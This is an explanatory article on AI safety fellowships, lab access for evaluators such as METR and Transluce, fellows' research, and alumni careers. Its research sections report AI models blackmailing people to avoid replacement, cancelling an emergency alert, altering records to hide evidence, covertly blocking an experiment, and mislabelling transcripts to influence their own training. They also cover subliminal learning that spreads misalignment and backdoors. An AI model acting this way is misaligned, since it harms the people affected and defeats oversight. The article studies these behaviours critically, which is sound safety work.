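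Some models are unavailable altogether. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap to the frontier is probably longer than 93 days. Labs do have such models; OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers at least one that is "internal-only".

Outsiders may soon know even less about them. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the best public model in Raschka's comparison three days later. If the pause lasts, open-weight models could catch up with the best public Claude model while Anthropic's own staff use considerably better ones. Fellows who use public APIs would have no better access than the public.

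### What METR saw inside Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, illustrates what deeper access makes possible. It assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and how staff used AI. The work took about 28 person-weeks (roughly two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks), not much more than the 21 weeks an OpenAI fellow has. METR differed from a fellow mostly in its access to employees and internal data.

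METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

An outsider could have attempted the first estimate using public benchmark scores, although less precisely. Without internal data, the second would have been little more than speculation, because a company's models can improve faster when it hires more people or buys more chips, and only the company knows how many it added. Even with that data, METR described its judgment as substantially uncertain.

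METR had similar access for reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that a February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

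METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey questions among the non-public documents that Anthropic shared. The public report included the survey's results, but it is much easier to judge how Anthropic framed the questions after reading them.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and a lot of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

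Under this arrangement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the acceleration assessment, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had happened and describe in general terms what was missing. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and they can't repeat the analysis as they could repeat a fellow's experiment on a public model.

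In October, Anthropic announced closer cooperation in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the team has six members and describes company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. These limits on Anthropic are tighter than those for the acceleration assessment, which began in August, probably under older terms.

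### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI now also lets some outsiders work inside the company, but not its fellows. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organizations that would examine its models and safeguards there: METR, Apollo, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

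It is still far more than a fellow gets:

| | OpenAI fellow | Transluce at OpenAI | METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 21 weeks | 6 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Inside information | None | Selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety documents, raw chains of thought | Data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews |
| Unreleased models | No | At least one | Not the focus |
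| Support from the lab | Stipend, API credits and other compute support | Compute, devices and workspace, but no payment | Free tokens, but no payment |
| Limits on publishing | None announced | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

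*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which a team of six from Apollo works inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned or under control. The team will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

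A fellow could study the second and fourth of these with open-weight models, and could train a small model to study the first. But to find out whether OpenAI's models are undermining its controls during internal use, a fellow would need the company's own records.

### Why do labs limit access?

OpenAI's fellowship announcement doesn't explain why fellows can't use its internal systems. But the companies have given reasons for limiting outside evaluators' access, and most of those reasons would apply to fellows too.

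Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It said its redactions from METR's assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

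These concerns are reasonable but also convenient for the companies. Information that would help a rival can also embarrass the lab, and outsiders can't tell why a company withheld it. It helps that METR and Transluce may disclose when redactions affected their conclusions.

Fellows are harder to fit into such arrangements. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows, while its current arrangement covers six METR researchers. Many fellows will also be looking for a job within months, possibly at a rival lab. Screening each fellow and reviewing each paper for secrets would take a lot of staff time and could delay publication, which would be a serious problem for a newcomer who has four or five months to produce a first paper.

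A lab could offer something in between. For example, OpenAI could let a few fellows read the raw chains of thought of models it has already released. This would help with agentic oversight without revealing anything about unreleased models. OpenAI would need to stop the text from leaking, since competitors could train models on it, but it faces the same problem with Transluce.

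## What research have fellows published?

OpenAI's pilot is still under way, and a news search in December 2026 found no papers, datasets or tools from its fellows. Anthropic's fellows have been publishing since 2025, so most of the evidence on what lab fellowships produce comes from them.

### How many fellows publish

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. By autumn, it was reporting that over 65% of more than 200 fellows had published work from their fellowship.

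That isn't necessarily a decline, because many of the 200 joined recently and may still be writing. For example, if 130 of exactly 200 participants had published, and 40 of the others were still in the program or finishing a paper, the rate among the remaining 160 would be 81%.

The earlier figure may also be based on very few people. Rumage attributes it to the first cohort, which had 10 to 15 places, so one more or one fewer paper would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

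The two figures also measure slightly different things. One counts fellows who produced a paper, which can include unpublished drafts, and the other counts fellows who published work, which can include software tools. Neither figure shows how many papers there were, since fellows often share one, or how much of the work passed peer review.

Even 65% is impressive for a four-month program that accepts people with no published papers. But Anthropic chose to showcase most of the projects below, and the typical fellow's paper has probably had much less influence.

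### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. Fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le, with several co-authors, studied whether such training can pass on a trait that never appears in the text. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans of Truthful AI.

The standard experiment, which *Mechanist* (2026) and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) both describe, has five steps:

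1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. The researchers throw out any response that has the wrong format or a possible link to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining responses. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher, but never sees the instruction about owls.
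5. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student becomes more likely to choose owls, despite training only on numbers. The fellows found that misalignment could spread in the same way, even with strict filtering. A company could therefore check every line of its training data, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a bad trait.

As a control, the fellows tried teachers and students with different base models, and the effect disappeared. This suggests that the numbers carry small statistical quirks that affect only a closely related model, rather than a coded message about owls, which a different model might also have been able to pick up.

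*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites a 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between different models when the unrelated questions covered a wide range of subjects. Anthropic still states in its summary that the effect "only occurs" with a shared base model. That is too strong, although a shared base model does give the most consistent results.

In *Beyond Owls* (2026), other researchers measured how much a student can pick up. Students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after they trained on data that had nothing to do with counting letters. Students could also acquire a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a particular trigger. They remained worse than their teachers in every case, so this kind of training is a poor way to copy a skill on purpose.

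*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes a study by Schrodi and colleagues that partly explains how the effect works. They traced most of the effect to a few "divergence tokens", the rare points in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. When they excluded those tokens from training, the trait mostly failed to transfer.

Several findings limit what the owl experiment can show:

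- The student may not have learned to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the teachers in these studies always liked the thing in question, so the student might have absorbed only the concept of owls and mentioned them more often.
- The student doesn't always learn the exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favorite colors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and found that similar colors tended to transfer together. A related color sometimes gained more than the teacher's own favorite.
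- The effect is fragile. According to a result cited in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the trait disappears when the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differs between training and testing.

This fragility is only partly reassuring, because the effect also occurs outside the original setting. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own writing, scored by another model with a hidden trait. The trait could still reach the student through the scores. Labs commonly use models as judges in training, so this setup may be closer to how a trait would spread in practice.

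Developers don't yet have a complete defense. The student is less likely to absorb the trait if the training examples include the instruction that caused it, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* notes that methods like this work only if the developer already knows what trait to look for.

### Agentic misalignment

Anthropic also credits its fellows with a 2025 study of how AI agents behave when they can reach their goal, or avoid replacement, only by doing harm. Aengus Lynch was the first author. The team tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in fictional companies, where each could read sensitive information and send emails on its own.

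In the best-known scenario, the model learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model can accept being replaced or use the affair to blackmail that person.

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that many models chose blackmail, with rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Futurism reported that the rates came from 100 samples. At that sample size, the gap between 96% and 80% is very unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 80% and 79% is too small to show a real difference.

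Some models also helped with corporate espionage. In the most extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Most of the models were willing to do so when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

The researchers acknowledged that the scenarios are artificial. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real situations usually offer better options. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". The percentages therefore describe how often a model did harm once researchers had removed the alternatives, not how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use.

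A more general criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and saw human traits in animals that may only have been repeating signs to get food. Summerfield and colleagues wanted AI researchers to use proper control conditions, consider more ordinary explanations and avoid language that implies AI models have minds.

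The fellows' study relies less on anecdotes than the ape research did, because it counted outcomes over many runs. But its language is less careful than the ape research's, because the researchers wrote that the models "calculated" harm "as the optimal path", and a count of outcomes can't establish that the models reasoned that way.

Anthropic later found evidence for one of the more mundane explanations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training had a gap because it consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included almost nothing about acting as an agent. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behave as an AI in such a story would. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

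This doesn't make the behavior harmless, since an agent that sends a threatening email because it is imitating science fiction has still sent the email. But it does suggest a remedy. Kutasov and colleagues tried several, measuring the average rate of misbehavior across blackmail and two similar tests:

- They trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm in similar scenarios. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%.
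- They used similar examples in which the AI also explained its values. The rate fell to about 3%.
- They used a much smaller set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives good advice. This worked as well as the second method with about one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the chats looked nothing like the tests.

The third method is the most encouraging, because the model can't have succeeded by memorizing what to do in a blackmail test. That matters because Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

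The original scenarios are now of little use for testing new models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios 48 times, and each time the model either refused or ran out of space while refusing. The models may have become safer, or the published scenarios may have been in their training data. Because of the second possibility, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training predated the original study's release.

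### The 2026 follow-up

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) replaced the old scenarios with new ones and tested newer models. Lynch worked on it as an Anthropic fellow. John Hughes and Samuel Bowman, who is one of the program's mentors, are at Anthropic. The other two authors are from MATS and the UK AI Security Institute.

In one scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to help wind up the company. The files show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder, who wants the record of it gone. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each model and counted how often it altered company records in a way that could hide the evidence:

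| Model | Runs with altered records, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 | 17 each |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 13 each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 each |

The researchers warn against treating this as a ranking. They developed the scenario largely by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and a different version might have caught other models altering records. Twenty runs is also a small number, since a model that alters records 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of altering none in 20 runs.

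In another scenario, agents at an AI company were assigned an experiment they objected to on moral grounds. Many blocked or changed it without permission, but nearly all of those told the team. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Its outputs also mentioned the possibility of being in a test more often than any other model's did, so its behavior may not reflect what it would do in real work.

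The most careful experiment examined models that grade other models. A judge model read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and had to label whether the Claude model had complied, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

The researchers then changed what they told the judge about how Anthropic would use the labels. When they said a "non-compliant" label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they said a "compliant" label would count against a model, its error rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts stayed the same, so the stated consequences must have caused most of the errors. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this kind of control condition.

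Judges from other companies made far fewer errors; GPT-5.5's error rate was 11.1% in the first condition. But the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, mainly distressing experiments on AI models and mass surveillance. They did not search as hard for subjects that might sway GPT or Gemini.

When the researchers spelled out that any refusal counts as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because it began declining to give a label. A developer can work with a judge that openly declines, but a wrong label could enter the training data unnoticed.

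### Petri, a tool for auditing models

Lynch and colleagues ran their agent simulations with Petri, an open-source tool that also came out of the fellowship. Fronsdal was first author of the 2025 paper on it. Petri automates most of the work of testing an idea about a model's behavior. Doing this by hand means inventing a company, writing its emails, building fake software tools and reading pages of output.

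A researcher writes a short instruction in plain English, such as "see whether the model flatters a user who has a bad business plan". An "auditor" model invents the situation, plays the user and simulates any tools. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A "judge" model then scores the conversation for problems such as deception or flattery, so the researcher can read the worst examples first.

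In the first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behavior, slightly below GPT-5. Anthropic cautioned that this score is hard to compare with the others because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested.

In tests with the tool, some models also tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. Kutasov and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for blackmail by models.

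Of all the fellows' projects, Petri probably has the clearest practical use. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version in its own tests of Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop models from noticing that they are being tested.

Other researchers have also built on Petri. *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates methods for finding hidden behaviors in models, ran 106 of Petri's scenarios three times on each model, producing about 318 transcripts per model. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used Petri's scenarios to develop more realistic tests.

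Petri's main weakness is that it relies on AI models to audit and judge. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that results can depend on the background material the auditor gets. Lynch and colleagues saw the mislabeling problem in Petri's auditor too, after they asked it to write a report and give a label at the end. Anyone who relies on Petri's scores should therefore read some of the transcripts, as Anthropic recommends.

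### Open-source circuit tracing

Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on circuit-tracer, software that helps researchers find the internal steps that led a model to a particular answer. Petri, by contrast, examines what a model does from the outside. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic mentored the two fellows.

Much of a language model's processing happens in blocks of artificial neurons that are hard to interpret. Circuit tracing replaces each block with a "transcoder", which imitates how the block turns inputs into outputs, but uses features that are easier to understand. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable idea, such as Texas or the past tense.

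The software then draws an attribution graph, a network of arrows from the words in the prompt, through the active features, to the possible next words. Each arrow has a strength. For an arrow from a source *s* to a target *t*, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here *a* is how active the source feature is, and *w* is how strongly it affects the target. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 would contribute 0.6.

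Suppose a model correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph might show an arrow from "Dallas" to a Texas feature, and another from that feature to "Austin". The researcher could then suppress the Texas feature and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the graph has probably missed something.

The graphs are incomplete. Transcoders imitate the original blocks imperfectly, so each graph includes error terms for what they miss. The method also holds the model's attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model focused on one word rather than another. Outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

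Anthropic says in its summary that the fellows "introduced a new method", but later papers divide the credit differently. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* credits Lindsey, Ameisen and their colleagues with inventing attribution graphs, and Hanna's team with adapting them to a simpler kind of transcoder. The fellows' largest contribution was arguably making the lab's method available to people outside it.

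Many people have used circuit-tracer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls it the open-source reference implementation and tries to reduce the manual labeling of groups of features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the approach to a model that also handles images, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a software library for a more complex type of transcoder.

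Hanna and Ameisen also continued to work together. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), they used circuit-tracer to study whether a model writing a rhyme chooses the rhyming word in advance. They limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs use too much memory.

### Does AI help stop people from learning?

Some fellows study people instead of models. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI assistant helps them. Judy Hanwen Shen was the fellow, and Alex Tamkin is a program mentor who works at Anthropic. They argue that this matters for safety because people who supervise AI-written code need to understand code well enough to find the mistakes.

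The experiment had 52 participants, most of them professional or freelance software developers. None had used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the entire solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to PPC Land. Press reports of a "17% lower" score refer to this gap of 17 percentage points. The gap was largest in debugging, the skill that matters most for checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they had to fix more of their own errors. The median participant ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it.

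The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because of how Shen and Tamkin designed the tasks. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI finished faster because the others struggled with basic Python unrelated to Trio. For the main study, the researchers added hints to remove that problem, which also removed most of the speed advantage.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

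| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
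| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

This table is the weakest part of the evidence, though it has the most practical appeal. The groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so people who asked for explanations may have been more curious and might have scored well without AI too.

The main comparison is much stronger because the researchers assigned people at random and registered their plan in advance. But with 26 people in each group, the true effect could reasonably be anything from small to very large. The study also quizzed people immediately after about an hour of learning, so it can't show whether the gap would last for months.

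In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objected to people treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". The AI group was in fact slightly faster on average, but the paper does support the narrower claim that people learn less about a new tool when they let AI do the work.

Other research is mostly consistent with this. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse after losing access to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those connected with elite competitions. That study was observational, so it can't establish what caused the difference.

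*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the wider evidence. Controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate results but leaves their ability to work without it unchanged or lower. However, nobody has shown this happening across the whole workforce.

A fellow could run a trial like this without special access to a model. Shen and Tamkin paid participants $150 each, or about $7,800 for the 52 in the main study. That is roughly half of one month's compute budget, though the four pilots and the recruitment platform would have added to the cost.

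### Security projects, and work from Astra and MATS

Fellows Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian studied how well AI agents can find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng mentored them. The agents found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million, and Anthropic took this as evidence that profitable attacks by autonomous agents had become technically possible.

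Anthropic put another fellow's project directly into its products. The project was a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method can use a handful of examples to block a whole class of similar attacks. Anthropic describes it as a key part of the protections for its more capable models.

Constellation's Astra program produced *AI 2027*, a scenario rather than an experiment. Readers can test it only by comparing its dated predictions with what happens.

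MATS fellows often work on the same problems as Anthropic's fellows, sometimes with the same tools or on the same papers. Anthropic listed MATS fellows among Petri's first users, and Alex Serrano of MATS co-wrote the 2026 follow-up on agentic misalignment.

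## What do fellows do afterwards?

Many former fellows work in AI safety. Constellation and MATS each report that about 80% do, although Constellation's figure covers only Astra's first cohort. Anthropic has hired more than a third of its past fellows. No program has published good evidence on how many fellows would have found similar jobs without a fellowship.

### What the programs report

| Program | Share | Who is counted | What counts | Sample |
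|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 40% | First cohort | Joined Anthropic full-time | 10 to 15 places planned |
| Anthropic | 25% to 50% | Previous cohorts | Received an offer | Not given |
| Anthropic | Over 35% | Past cohorts | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety | Not given |
| Astra | Over 80% | First cohort | Works full-time in AI safety, for any employer | Not given |
| MATS, 2026 call for applications | About 80% | Alumni | Works directly in AI safety or security | 446 fellows in total, method not given |
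| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | First four programs | Works or interns on alignment, or researches it independently | 72 people, 46% response rate |

Anthropic counts only the fellows it hired itself, so this table doesn't show that Astra is twice as good at finding people jobs. A fellow who left for the UK AI Security Institute would count as a success in Astra's figure but wouldn't be included in any of Anthropic's three. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows into full-time safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. If as many went to other organizations as to Anthropic, the total would be over 70%, not far from the other two programs' figures.

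Offer rates also differ from joining rates, because some people turn offers down. The range of 25% to 50% probably runs from the lowest offer rate of any Anthropic cohort to the highest. A cohort's offer rate should be at least as high as its joining rate, so the first cohort must be in the upper part of that range.

The programs' fellows have also had different amounts of time to find work. Constellation reports where Astra's first cohort works now. Members of that cohort began *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025, so they have had a long time to find jobs. Some of Anthropic's past fellows finished only recently.

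### What 35% of 200 fellows would mean

Anthropic's 35% figure covers only past cohorts, while its total of more than 200 participants includes fellows who hadn't finished, so multiplying the two to get about 70 people isn't reliable. Anthropic published both figures before its October 18 application cutoff. On that date, the cohort that started on July 20 still had about a month left, and the late-September cohort had barely begun.

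Anthropic hasn't published the size of those two cohorts. The number of people it hired depends a lot on them:

| Fellows still in the program | Past fellows | 35% of past fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 70 |
| 40 | 160 | 56 |
| 80 | 120 | 42 |

The true count could be somewhat higher than in any row, because "more than 200" and "over 35%" are both minimums. The figure also leaves out anyone who joined Anthropic to work on something other than safety, such as making training faster. Fellows who went back to finish a degree might still join next year.

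The older figure of over 40% could mean as few as five people out of 10, or seven out of 15, because Anthropic planned only 10 to 15 places for its pilot. With so few people, the difference between 40% and 35% is not evidence that fellows now find it harder to get hired. Anthropic has almost certainly hired several times as many fellows from the later cohorts as from the first.

### How good are the MATS surveys?

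MATS has published more about its alumni than the other programs have, which also makes the weaknesses easier to see.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), the latest MATS survey with a published response rate, covers people who took part in the program between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only the first group is close to what Constellation counts, though it includes interns.

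A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't reply. About 56 of the 72 who did, or 78%, were in alignment work. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left a field probably answer surveys about it less often, so the real figure was most likely below 78%.

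MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It didn't publish a response rate, but the rate was about 28% if the 446 fellows mentioned in its call for applications come from the same cohorts. The rate would be higher if the 446 include people who joined after the survey.

According to the summary of the 2025 results, between 50% and "80%+" of respondents in each cohort worked for an AI safety nonprofit or company. That is hard to reconcile with the accompanying table, whose percentages imply that 101 of 106 people worked at AI safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs. At least 81 people would have to be in both groups. A job on a lab's safety team might count as both, but the categories aren't clearly defined, and there may be an error. MATS recommends treating the survey as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

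The figure of about 80% in MATS's call for applications may have a different basis. In 2024, MATS was looking up where each of its alumni worked, mostly from public information, because the survey was incomplete. That would be a better method, since it doesn't depend on who replies, but MATS doesn't say there whether the 80% comes from it.

### Would they have found these jobs anyway?

A fellowship's effect depends on what its fellows would have done without it, so even a perfect count of alumni in safety jobs wouldn't measure that effect. Programs that accept a few percent of applicants pick people with strong research records and good references, and many employers want the same people.

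Suppose 80 of a program's 100 fellows now work in AI safety. If 60 of the 100 best rejected applicants do too, and the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, the program is responsible for roughly 20 of those careers.

If half of those 20 people took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the field gained only 10 researchers. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have got there anyway and the employer wouldn't have found someone as good.

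Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programs, including Anthropic's, Astra and MATS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Searches in December 2026 found no later study that supplies the missing evidence.

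The 2024 MATS survey suggests that the problem is serious, because 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the program. That seems right, although they may still have needed its help to find a mentor.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments that MATS's main goal is to get people into safety careers as fast as possible. MATS chooses the strongest applicants, and Kidd reasons that they would presumably take a full-time job instead if they could get one. This is a good argument that the fellowship was their best option at the time, but not that they would still have been looking for a job a year later without it.

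Helping people start sooner is valuable, since someone who starts a year earlier does an extra year of work, but the evidence that fellowships do this is thin. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. These are alumni's own guesses about what would have happened without the program.

A fellowship can also create jobs that didn't exist before. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the model-testing organization Apollo Research, has said that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If he is right, Apollo's creation may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, yet it would barely change a placement rate.

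How the programs help is unclear too. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had made the difference, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger resume may mostly help alumni compete with other candidates rather than do better research, though it also saves employers some screening work.

### How a program could find out

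Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. The programs already have applicants' scores, and anyone can look up who works at a safety organization. Researchers could check whether each person works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Programs would need a legal basis or fresh consent to use the applications this way.

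This design works best when the ranking near the cutoff is close to random, and evidence from MATS suggests it may be. Applications explained little of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so the last person admitted and the first person rejected are probably similar.

The main difficulty is small sample sizes. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. A study comparing employment in the two groups would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, but would often miss a smaller one. Smaller programs would have to pool their data.

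Many of the 63 will also have joined another program. The comparison would then show how much better MATS was than their next choice, which is useful to applicants, but not what fellowships achieve as a whole. It also wouldn't show how much a program helps its best fellows, because they were never near the cutoff.

Choosing among the strongest applicants by lottery would give clearer results. Kidd objects that AI may reach human level within a few years, so every cohort matters, and that picking slightly worse fellows could waste top mentors' time. That is a reason against holding a lottery, but not against looking up what happened to applicants a program rejected two years ago.

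*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses this method to study how a publication affects a researcher's career. It compares authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected.

### A way into safety work, or a recruiting channel?

When a lab hires the fellows it funds, supporters can see this as bringing new people into safety work. Anthropic says its successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, among other fields. If a security engineer leaves an online retailer, spends four months studying AI control and then joins a lab's safety team, the safety field has probably gained someone.

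The fellowship also lets the employer see several months of a fellow's work and the fellow find out what the job is like before taking it.

People hired this way can later train others. Kidd says Sara Price got into the field because of MATS. She now works at Anthropic and is a potential mentor in its fellowship. This matters because mentors seem scarcer than beginners. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers.

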